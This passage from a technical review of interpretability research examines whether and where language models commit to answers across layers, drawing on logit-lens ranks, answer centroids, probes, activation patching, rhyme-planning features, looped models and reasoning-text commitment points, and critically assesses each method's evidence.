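| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 34–60% |

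The accuracies are for CommonsenseQA. The last column covers all four datasets and is calculated from the paper's average ranks. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, for example, the eventual answer's average rank improved from 2.42 at layer 24 to 1.01 at layer 25. Its rank at the last layer is exactly 1, because the eventual answer is defined as the one ranked first there. So 1.41 of the remaining 1.42 places of improvement came at layer 25.

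For Qwen, an average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the eventual answer already ranked first on 99 of them. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the accuracies are values at single layers or averages over all the layers on each side of the jump, but this hardly matters for Qwen, because the ranks show that the jump happened over one layer.

The results for the other three models are much less clear-cut. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer's average rank improved only from 2.72 to 1.97. The mean and standard deviation imply that another letter still ranked first on at least 45 of the 100 questions at the layer where the model supposedly commits to an answer. Cutting off the layers after the jump, which the paper suggests as a way to save computation, would reduce Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to 0.63.

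The paper includes three checks on Qwen and Llama:

- **Fine-tuning.** One round of further training on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset left the layer at 25 in Qwen and at 18 in Llama, except that on SuperGPQA it moved Llama's layer from 23 to 18.
- **Number of options.** With three, four or five options on QASC, the layer stayed the same and the accuracy before it stayed fairly close to chance.
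- **Labels.** The layer also stayed the same with ordinary or roman numerals, but the jump was less sharp with roman ones. Qwen's accuracy on QASC went from 0.31 to 0.70 with letters and ended at 0.72. With roman numerals it went from 0.27 to 0.57 and ended at 0.77, so the later layers contributed much more.

The paper concludes that the architecture, not training, determines the layer where the jump occurs. The fine-tuning check is too weak to show this, because the fine-tuning trained only a small correction to the existing weights. Llama and Mistral both have 32 layers, yet their jumps occur at layers 18 and 20. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require training the same architecture from scratch several times and checking whether the jump stays at the same layer.

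The pattern was weaker in a short test on maths word problems. Qwen's top token tended to stabilise around layer 25 at several points in its written solutions, but the lower-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern.

### The steepest layer always exists

Any curve has a steepest step, so finding a hard decision layer in every model is not evidence that the answer arrives at one layer. If the average rank improved from 2.5 to 1 in nearly equal steps over 36 layers, each step would be about 0.04, and a little noise would make one of them the largest. That layer would then meet the definition of the hard decision layer. The evidence has to come from the size of the step and from whether it recurs at the same layer.

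In Qwen, the same layer recurs across all four datasets. If each dataset's layer were picked at random from the model's 36, all four would match about once in 47,000 tries. With only 100 questions, Granite's one-layer shift could easily be noise, but Llama's move from layer 18 to 23 is harder to dismiss. However, the four datasets share a prompt format and the same four answer letters, so the recurring layer may be involved in producing a letter in this format rather than in choosing an answer in general.

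The definition also contains an error as printed. The formula is

$$\ell_{HDL} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell}(1) - \overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1}(1)\right]$$

where $\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell}(1)$ is the average rank of the eventual answer at layer $\ell$. Because a lower rank is better, this picks the layer at which the eventual answer loses the most ground. Layer 25 of Qwen would score 1.01 − 2.42 = −1.41 on CommonsenseQA, which is about as far from the maximum as possible. The two terms need to change places. The paper's wording describes a decrease in rank, and the reported layers match the wording, so this is probably a misprint that didn't affect the results.

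### Ranks can jump while scores rise evenly

A rank records only the order of the options, so it can change suddenly when nothing else does. Suppose that A is the eventual answer and gains 0.5 logits in every layer, while the three rivals stay where they are:

| Layer | A | B | C | D | A's lead over its best rival | A's rank | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −1.35 | 4 | 9% |
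| 2 | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.85 | 4 | 14% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 4 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.15 | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.65 | 1 | 41% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +1.15 | 1 | 54% |

Every layer adds exactly the same amount to A, and A's probability rises smoothly throughout. A goes from last place to first between layers 3 and 4, and stays there, only because the three other answers happen to be close together. The rank definition therefore counts layer 4 as the place where the model decides.

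This can't explain Qwen's result by itself. If the answer to every question rose at the same steady rate, it would overtake the other candidates later on questions where it started further behind, and the average rank would improve over many layers. The average can jump suddenly across a whole dataset only if something makes the answer overtake the other candidates at about the same layer on most questions.

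A preference for certain letters, shared by all the questions, could make the answer seem to arrive suddenly at one layer. Suppose that at layer 24 the logit lens gives B an extra 3 logits, C an extra 2 and A an extra 1 on every question, while the question's content gives the eventual answer an extra 0.8. The order is then always B, C, A, D. If the eventual answers are spread evenly over the four letters, their average rank is 2.5 and they rank first 25% of the time. If layer 25 then removes the shared preference and raises the content signal to 0.9, the eventual answer ranks first on every question, although the evidence for it has barely changed.

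The published numbers don't rule this out. Ranks spread evenly from 1 to 4 have a standard deviation of 1.12, and Qwen's ranks just before the jump averaged between 2.2 and 2.5, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.17. A random order and a fixed preference for certain letters would both produce numbers like these. It would be easy to check by subtracting each letter's average logit at each layer before ranking, or by repeating each question with the options in a different order.

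### Near-chance accuracy and what the lens can read

The paper treats accuracy of around 25% before the jump as a sign that the model has not yet selected an answer. That accuracy could also result from a failure of the logit lens, because later layers may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, into those produced by top quarks and ordinary ones. Through the first four attention layers, the lens showed almost no difference between the two classes. At the next block, the average score jumped to about +3.7 for top-quark jets and fell to about −2.5 for the others. The paper calls it premature to conclude that the network commits at that block, because training had fitted the output step only to states from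 the end of the network, and low readings at earlier layers may just reflect that mismatch.

There is some evidence of the same problem in the language models. On the same QASC questions, Llama's accuracy before the jump was 0.28 with letters as labels and 0.43 with ordinary numerals. With 100 questions, 0.43 is about four standard errors above chance. Since only the labels differed, Llama has probably worked out a good deal about some of the answers by then, which the logit lens detects with numerals but misses with letters. Mistral's accuracy before its jump on CommonsenseQA was also well above chance, at 0.45. *The Hard Decision Layer* acknowledges that intermediate layers may favour other forms of an option, such as "b" or "second", which its ranking ignores.

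*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) compared the logit lens with intrinsic dimension, a measure that doesn't use the output step. The intrinsic dimension of a set of states is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe how they vary. Across 28 open models, it was typically between 5 and 37, though each state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, it usually rose to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. On multiple-choice questions, the sharpest rise in logit-lens accuracy tended to come at or just after that peak.

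The states themselves also change at about that depth, so the jump is less likely to be purely a fault of the lens. But a fall in dimension doesn't show that the answer was missing beforehand, and Joshi and colleagues describe the link as correlational. They also found more gradual transitions in tasks such as arithmetic, where the model has to write the answer instead of picking a label.

### Answer centroids

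Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, used open questions and avoided the output step. The dataset contains 2,256 facts but only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions share an answer. For example, "Argentina" is the answer to "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" and to questions about certain towns and films. Rana put each question, in up to three wordings, to four instruction-tuned models with between one and nine billion parameters.

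For each answer at each layer, Rana computed a centroid, which is the average of the final-position states for all the questions to which the model gave that answer. This includes wrong answers, so a question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" contributes to the centroid for Chile. Rana used half of the subjects to compute the centroids and the other half for the test questions.

Readability at a layer is the share of test questions for which the model's state at that layer is closer to the centroid of the answer it gives than to the centroid of any other answer of the same kind. Before measuring distances, Rana kept only the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescaled them to count equally, because a few very large ones would otherwise determine every distance. The onset layer is the first at which readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak.

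| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Readability one layer before | Readability at onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The onset, defined as the point where half of the rise in readability has occurred, came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Any rising curve has such a point and a steepest layer, but steps of 39 to 48 percentage points in one layer are large. Averaging across questions can't have produced these steps, because a 39-point rise in one layer means that at least 39% of the questions became readable in that layer.

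Two controls show how much of this could come from the procedure. When Rana paired the states with answers to other questions, readability was 6% to 8%. A vector built only from the spelling of the question, which might indicate that a name is Japanese, reached 11% to 18%. Readability from the models' states was higher than both even before the onset, at 20% to 55%. Rana suggests that this early signal comes from what a model associates with the subject's name before it retrieves the fact.

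The centroids also follow the answer rather than the type of question. Late in Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one type of question, such as those about citizenship, identified answers to other types 91% of the time, compared with 94% for ordinary centroids. Removing the output vectors of all 62 answer names from the states made no difference. So a centroid is more than the direction that raises the logit of "Argentina". It could still be part of an earlier plan to say the word, and Rana's tests can't rule that out.

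### Moving a state to another answer

To find out whether the later layers use this information, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and moved the final-position state from the centroid of the wrong answer towards that of the right one:

$$h' = h + c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}$$

Here $h$ is the original state and the two $c$ terms are the centroids at that layer. The model then continued from $h'$ as usual. Rana tried seven depths, from 20% to 90% of the way through the network, and changed only one layer per run.

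Before the onset, the move corrected 0% to 1% of wrong answers. After it, the success rate rose with depth. At 90% of depth, the move corrected 97% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma, 94% in Qwen and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Moving a state towards a randomly chosen third answer made the model give that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the effect isn't limited to correct answers.

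The late success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the centroids are farther apart at later layers. Moving from one centroid to another covers a distance only 3% to 5% as long as the state itself at 20% of depth, but 42% to 49% as long at 90%. A change that large, so close to the output, could write the answer directly into the state. Rana acknowledges this and considers the contrast around the onset better evidence.

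That contrast is smaller but still holds when the moves have similar sizes. At the last tested depth before the onset, a move of 5% to 8% of the state's length corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. At the first tested depth at or after the onset, a half-length move, equal to 6% to 8% of the state's length, corrected 4% to 16%. Rana also tested larger moves in Llama-3.2-1B, where a move of 17% corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer and at most 2% at earlier layers. Even a move of 44% at an early layer corrected no more than 4%, the same as a random move.

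I think this is the best evidence for a special layer, but it is limited. The moves all act on the final position, along the direction that separates the centroids at each layer. Their failure at early layers shows that this direction has little influence there, but the network may already have worked out the answer at another position or in another form.

### How sudden is the arrival?

Readability has the same weakness as ranks, because it counts only which centroid is closest. A state could approach the right centroid steadily, but readability would register a change only at the layer where that centroid became the closest. Rana therefore also measured tightness, which is the spread between the centroids divided by the scatter of the questions around their own centroid. The distances were measured in the original, unscaled states.

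Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a log scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer made up 16% to 32% of that rise, whereas two average steps would make up 5% to 13%, depending on the number of layers in the model. Tightness therefore rose unusually fast around the onset, but most of the rise happened in other layers, and it continued for about ten layers afterwards. The jump in readability is sharp partly because readability counts only which answer ranks first.

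The jump was also smaller for sports, at 7 to 19 points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. Sports are the only answers in the dataset that aren't names, so a sudden arrival may be typical of retrieving names and less so of other answers. But sports also have at most ten candidates and only one type of question, and Rana can't tell which of these differences matters.

The model doesn't always give the answer that leads at the onset. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple-choice. In near misses, the centroid of the right answer had a median rank of 1 or 2 at the onset, depending on the model. For models with a median of 1, the state was closest to the right answer's centroid in at least half of the near misses, but the model still answered wrong. Some of these cases may be measurement errors, but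 in others the later layers may have changed the answer.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both papers. The answer arrives at layer 18 for multiple-choice letters and at layer 15 for open questions, so neither layer is where Llama decides its answers in general. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and methods differ.

### Top tokens settle in order

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, asked what a model does after its top-ranked token has stopped changing. They defined a stabilisation layer for each place in the ranking, after which the token in that place no longer changes. In GPT2-XL, under the logit lens, the top-ranked token tended to settle first, then the second-ranked, and so on down to the fifth. They counted only cases in which the top-ranked token had settled by 85% of the way through the network. They found similar patterns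 in an image model and, down to third place, in a speech model.

They interpret this as a series of separate tasks, in which the network first determines the top token and then switches to the second. Such sharp transitions would count against iterative inference. But a ranking can show sharp transitions even when the scores change evenly, as in the four-option example.

The definition also comes close to requiring this order. When a new token takes first place, the token that held it has to move down, usually into second place, so second place changes too and can rarely become final before first place does. Lower-ranked tokens also tend to have closer scores, so small late updates can reorder them more easily.

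A result from Lioubashevski and colleagues supports this reading. GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same order down to fourth place. A simple classifier could also tell from the untrained model's states which place would settle next, with 86% accuracy when chance was 33%. They conclude that the pattern is inherent in the architecture. An untrained network has no knowledge to base an answer on, so the order in which places settle can't be evidence of a learned decision.

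The researchers also intervened on the model's internal states. In one text, GPT2-XL predicted "artist" at two positions. The prediction stabilised at layer 25 at the first position and at layer 40 at the second. When they inserted the layer 25 state from the first position into layer 26 at the second, the prediction stabilised there immediately. Across 200 pairs, this happened often when the inserted state came from the stabilisation layer or later, and almost never when it came from an earlier layer. They take this as evidence of an internal switch that marks the top token as fixed.

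A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a switch, is that the inserted state continues much as it did in its original run. The two positions share most of their context, and in the original run the leader didn't change again after layer 25. If the state came from before layer 25, the leader still had to change at least once. The result isn't guaranteed, because the second position can attend to somewhat different text.

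### Models that repeat their layers

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each token. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight of these models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Looped models largely avoid the problem of reading intermediate states, because every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass, where the model's output step normally takes over.

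A token's decision iteration is the first pass after which the model's top choice for that token never changes. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the generated answers had settled after one pass. In LoopUS, which its developers converted from an ordinary Qwen model, 33% had settled after one pass and 96% after two. The exception was Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, which also started at 33% but took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

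We can infer less about single layers from these results than the name suggests. One pass through the larger Ouro models covers 48 layers, more than most of the models above have in total. Huginn's block has only 4 layers, so it looks slower when measured in passes than in layers. Block size doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Rec-OLMo's block has only 6 layers and most of its tokens were still fixed after one pass.

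The averages also include every token in the written answers. Many of these are easy to predict from the text before them, such as the rest of a word or a phrase copied from the question. Even if a high share of tokens are decided early, the few that determine whether a maths solution is right could still be decided late.

The computation can continue after the leading token is fixed. Olszowiec and colleagues added up the KL divergence between the output distributions of successive passes and calculated the share that came after the decision iteration. That share was 73% to 88% in the six models that fix most tokens in the first pass, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing. In Ouro-1.4B, the state kept changing by large amounts until the last pass for more than 80% of tokens. In Huginn, 46% of the change in the output came after the leading token was fixed.

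The definition of the decision iteration leaves open whether a small disturbance in a later pass could have reversed the outcome.

### Arrival and choice

The sharp change at one layer is probably real in at least some cases. It doesn't come from averaging. In Rana's work, it doesn't depend on the model's output step, and the effect of moving a state changes at about the same depth. Qwen's jump on multiple-choice questions is also too large and consistent to be just the steepest step of a noisy curve, though it still needs to be checked for shared letter preferences. For Llama, Mistral and Granite, the multiple-choice results support only faster change over a range of layers. The order in which top tokens settle provides almost no evidence for a decision layer.

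But an answer can arrive at a layer without being chosen there. Suppose that a feed-forward block retrieves "Argentina" at the position of Ponce's name at layer 8, and an attention head copies it to the final position at layer 15. Every measurement at the final position would show a jump at layer 15, even though that layer only delivers the answer. Changing the state at the final position before layer 15 would not change the answer, because the attention head would still copy it there. Rana suggests that something like this may explain why early moves fail, but hasn't tested it. In multiple choice, a model could also choose the option before it produces the letter.

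Measuring the lead directly would show how much of the jump comes from ranks. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable quantity, the logit of the reference answer minus that of its strongest rival at each layer:

$$\Delta M_\ell = z_\ell(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_\ell(y)$$

To study decisions, one should set $y^*$ to the answer the model eventually gives, right or wrong, and record $\Delta M_\ell$ separately for each question after removing any bias the lens has toward particular labels. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) already uses margins of this kind to study looped models. Training a probe at each layer would help to show whether the lens causes the low accuracy before the jump, as long as the probe's test questions cover subjects absent from its training data.

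Distinguishing where the answer arrives from where it is chosen would require intervening at earlier positions too. If replacing the state at "Ponce" with the state for a Chilean writer changes the answer at layer 8 but not after layer 15, then the final position received the information from "Ponce" between those layers. A second experiment could change the name in the prompt to the Chilean writer's while keeping layer 15's contribution to the final position fixed at its original value. If the answer still changed to "Chile", the information must have reached the output by another route, and layer 15 would fail the bottleneck test even in the model with the sharpest jump.

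## Is there one decision, or several at different layers and tokens?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter labels it. To finish a rhyming couplet, it has to choose a sound, a word with that sound, and a line that leads up to the word. A model could make these choices at different layers or tokens, so researchers who report different decision layers may be locating different choices.

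### The option and its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B choose an option separately from how they choose its letter. Their prompts listed four options on separate lines, such as "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token was the letter. They used 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and 100 trivial questions that state an object's colour and then ask for it.

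Linear probes were trained to identify the winning option from the model's state at several positions after the list of options. At the line break after the last option, the probe became accurate in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply. A probe can therefore identify the winning option before the model processes the word "Answer".

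In the probe's training prompts, the first option always had the letter A. A probe that outputs "A" might therefore be detecting either the letter or the first place in the list. Wong and colleagues distinguished the two by shuffling the letters, leaving the option texts where they were, and testing the same probe without retraining it. For example:

| | Original prompt | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
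| First line | (A) white | (C) white |
| Second line | (B) grey | (A) grey |
| Third line | (C) black | (D) black |
| Fourth line | (D) brown | (B) brown |
| Place of the right option | First | First |
| Right letter | A | C |

At the line break, the probe could still find the winner's place in the list in the middle layers, but its accuracy for the new letter collapsed at every layer. The pattern reversed at the end of the prompt, where accuracy for the new letter approached 100% in the late layers and accuracy for the place collapsed. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model first selects an option by its content and later converts it to a letter. However, the probe detects the option's place in the list, so it can't show whether the state represents "white" as the winner. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the probes were trained to predict the correct option or the model's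 own answer. The two rarely differ on easy questions, but only questions the model gets wrong could show that the early signal follows the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

This could also explain the jump in *The Hard Decision Layer*, which ranked only the letters and only at the final position. Qwen3-4B could have selected an option well before layer 25 and used that layer to match that option to its letter.

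### Changing the early winner

To find out whether the early signal affects the answer, Wong and colleagues made pairs of prompts with different right letters, by swapping either the letters or the contents of two options. They ran the first prompt (the clean run), and copied part of its state into a run on the second (the corrupted run). They measured the effect as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

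where $\ell$ is the logit of the clean run's answer letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference.

The first patches copied only the part of the state that the four-way probe uses. They had a negligible effect at the line break after the last option and at the word "Answer", but a large effect in the later layers at the final "(". So the early winner passes the readout test but fails the control test. The success at "(" is less informative than it looks, because any information that affects the answer has to reach the final position at some layer.

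Another experiment by Wong and colleagues gave a different result. They had also trained a yes-or-no probe to judge, from the line break after each option, whether that option was correct, which gave each option a correctness score. Suppose the clean prompt contains "(A) white" and "(B) grey", the corrupted prompt contains "(A) grey" and "(B) white", and white is the right answer to both. They copied the scores between options with the same letter, so grey received white's high score and white received grey's low one. This restored 75% of the difference in Llama and 38% in Qwen. When the prompts differed in their letters instead of their contents, it restored 87% and 45%.

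Copying the scores between options with the same text had almost no effect, or a negative one. Wong and colleagues take the contrast with copying by letter as a sign that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that White is the correct answer in both prompts, so copying by text replaces one high score with another and changes little. Copying by letter gives the wrong option a high score, and the model's answer moves towards that option.

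On this reading, later computation uses the options' separate scores and may never use the summary that the probe finds after the last option. Attention could bring the scores from the four line breaks to the final position, where the model could compare them. Alternatively, the model may use a summary of the winner, but in directions that the probe missed. Wong and colleagues caution that a patch could fail because the intervention is too narrow.

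### A right answer that loses

The right answer can also be readable inside a model that then gives a wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answers were equally often 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models gave all three answers about equally often.

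Yet linear probes could recover the right count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. They did so on words absent from their training data, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Their accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer (below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B).

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block added about 4 percentage points to this gap, the attention heads in the last layer about 9, and the last feed-forward block about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the late increase. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

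The gap is a poor measure of suppression, though. Suppose that before the last layer the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the right answer, "2", a probability of 1%, with the rest divided among unrelated words. The last layer then shifts most of the probability away from the unrelated words, which raises "1" to 60% and "2" to 30%. The gap grows from 1 point to 30, even though the right answer has become thirty times as likely and the odds between the two numbers haven't changed. The gap also has to be positive at the end, because the sample contains only wrong answers. The activation patching is better evidence because it uses logit differences. It identified one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that consistently worked against the right answer.

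The probes also don't show that the right count was ever the model's leading answer. They recovered letter counts from individual tokens with over 90% accuracy in the first layers of Qwen2.5-3B, so the state probably contains information about each token's spelling, from which a trained classifier can work out a count. A test could ask the model about one letter and probe for the count of another. If the probe did equally well, its success would not show that the model had worked out an answer.

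Balogh's figures for GPT-2 Small include clearer cases, in which the right token leads at some layer and then loses. If we call such a lead a decision that later layers reversed, then finding a decision wouldn't tell us what the model will output, which is one of the main reasons to look for where a model decides. An early readout is evidence of a decision only if the remaining layers preserve it, and the readout alone can't show whether they do.

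### Planning a rhyme

A model writing rhyming verse may choose a line's last word many tokens before writing it, because the earlier words often have to lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using units called features. Only a small number of features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts.

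Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes the main experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", Claude ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line. The researchers suppressed those two features and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they made the change at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

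If one token position controls the ending several words in advance and no other position does, it is a strong candidate for the place where the model decides its answer. But outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they don't have access to its weights.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Prolepsis is Jacopin's term for a pattern in which a model commits early, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one of them, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and added one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" to 46% when done at the last position, but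 left it near 0.000005% at every other position.

In Gemma, the effect peaked at the final token in 95 of 136 combinations of a prompt and a new rhyme (70%). The 70% for Claude is instead the success rate of the steering. Jacopin originally presented the peak as a replication of Claude's planning site. He corrected this in July 2026, because Claude's site was the line break, and his later tests had found that the line break had no causal effect in these models.

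### Why the final token wins

Jacopin reports those tests in the follow-up paper, which reanalyses 444 combinations from Gemma and Llama. In 247 of them, the peak was more than ten times the lowest value at any position, and all 247 peaked at the final token. Most of the cases outside the earlier 70% were therefore probably noise, recorded where the intervention had no effect.

But almost any intervention of this kind would have its largest effect at the final token. When Jacopin added randomly chosen features instead, 10 out of 10 in Gemma and 9 out of 10 in Llama also raised the word they promote by the largest amount there. Their effects were much smaller, at most 0.0004% in Gemma, against 48% for the rhyme feature. So the size of the effect depends on the feature, but the location mostly shows where it is easiest to influence the next token. The prompts also contained the whole line except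 its last word, so the model had nothing left to plan.

Jacopin then ended the prompts at the line break, so that the models had to write the fourth line, and steered them at that point. In Gemma, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word but still rhymes with "about". The steering had changed the next token but not the rhyme. Jacopin had selected these features because they promote particular words, so the experiment could have missed a plan stored in another form.

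His last test avoids that problem by not using features. He took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied Gemma's whole state at the following line break, at every layer, from one poem to the other. If the line break controlled the rhyme, Gemma should have rhymed with the other poem. It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would have detected a success rate of about 1.4%. Even without the patch, Gemma rhymed with its own poem in only 28% of lines, and Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems to be tested.

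The patch left the third line's last word in place, so Gemma could still attend to that word when generating the rhyme. The result shows that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in Gemma, but it doesn't rule out preparation elsewhere.

### Larger models choose the sound before the word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish two requirements for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model that stores a rhyme and later produces it, without changing the words that lead up to it, is planning forward only.

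Researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and added those from another couplet. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The largest model completed ordinary couplets with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. So in these models, the end of the first line controls the rhyme several words in advance.

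To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines that the model had written with and without steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete both versions. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the steered line led up to it no better than the unsteered one. When they gave the model the steered line without steering, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

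Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of the larger models suggests why. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. This brings over features for the rhyming sound, which raise the scores of suitable words. The model therefore selects the rhyming word only near the end of the second line. They found some exceptions in the largest model, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

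Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence for backward planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. Turning off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts where the model had failed made "an" more likely. The effect mostly disappeared when they froze all the other features, so the noun features seem to work through later ones that select the article. For nouns that take "a", the interventions had almost no effect, probably because "a" is the default.

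At that token, the model produces an article, but the choice of article depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. A logit-lens comparison of "a" and "an" would locate the choice of article but could miss the earlier selection of "accountant".

### Commitment in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer, so the answer depends on many passes through the layers, each of which can use the text from earlier passes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues looked for the sentence at which such a model settles on its answer in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026). They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on maths, logic and science problems.

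They cut each solution off after every sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer that the model gave. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the answer's most likely first token after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

There is always a largest increase, just as there is always a steepest layer, but in gpt-oss-20b it was typically 4.6 times larger than the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

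Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes assigned high confidence (69% on average) to a different answer and later switched away from it. The model would have given these intermediate guesses as its answer at that point, unlike the letter counts. On the maths problems, solutions with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without.

The definition doesn't require the largest increase to favour the final answer. If a model's confidence rises from 20% to 75% for the wrong answer 12, and it later switches to 15 with 90% confidence, the largest increase is still the one for 12. This seems to be rare in practice. In the cases that Scalena and colleagues kept from a set of competition maths problems, gpt-oss-20b always gave the same answer when cut off at the boundary as it did in its full solution.

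They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed 20% of the numbers in the solutions. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, but in only 61% when they came before it. The two conditions weren't equivalent, though, because changing the later numbers left the earlier reasoning intact, while the test of the earlier numbers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact version to fall back on. Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so errors in the later text can affect the answer.

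The boundary may also have little to do with a hidden internal event. If a sentence reads "so the total is 42", the model can copy 42 from the text when it has to answer, and its confidence will jump. A different model that read the same unfinished solution would probably jump at the same sentence. Scalena and colleagues limit their claim to the answer a model would give if forced to stop. They also kept only problems the model got wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence considerably, so the results provide little evidence about easier questions.

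Zhang and colleagues' definition depends instead on the size and stability of the lead, so the two definitions can identify different points in the same text. If the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 70%, 80%, 89% and 95% over four sentences, the largest increase comes at the first sentence, but the lead passes their threshold of 2 nats (a probability of about 88%) only at the third.

Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of commitment follows the model's answer even when the answer is wrong. In a task that compared two sums, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time. In eight of the wrong cases, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before stating it. The measure can therefore show when a model settles on a mistake, which probes for the correct answer can't. But it covers only the answer words that the researchers list in advance. The lead time also depends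 on the format, and was shorter with stricter templates.

Both definitions locate a point in the text rather than a layer, and the model has run its full stack of layers many times by then. Under either definition, a model could commit at the fortieth sentence and still need particular late layers to produce the answer at the end.

### Keeping the locus by naming the choice

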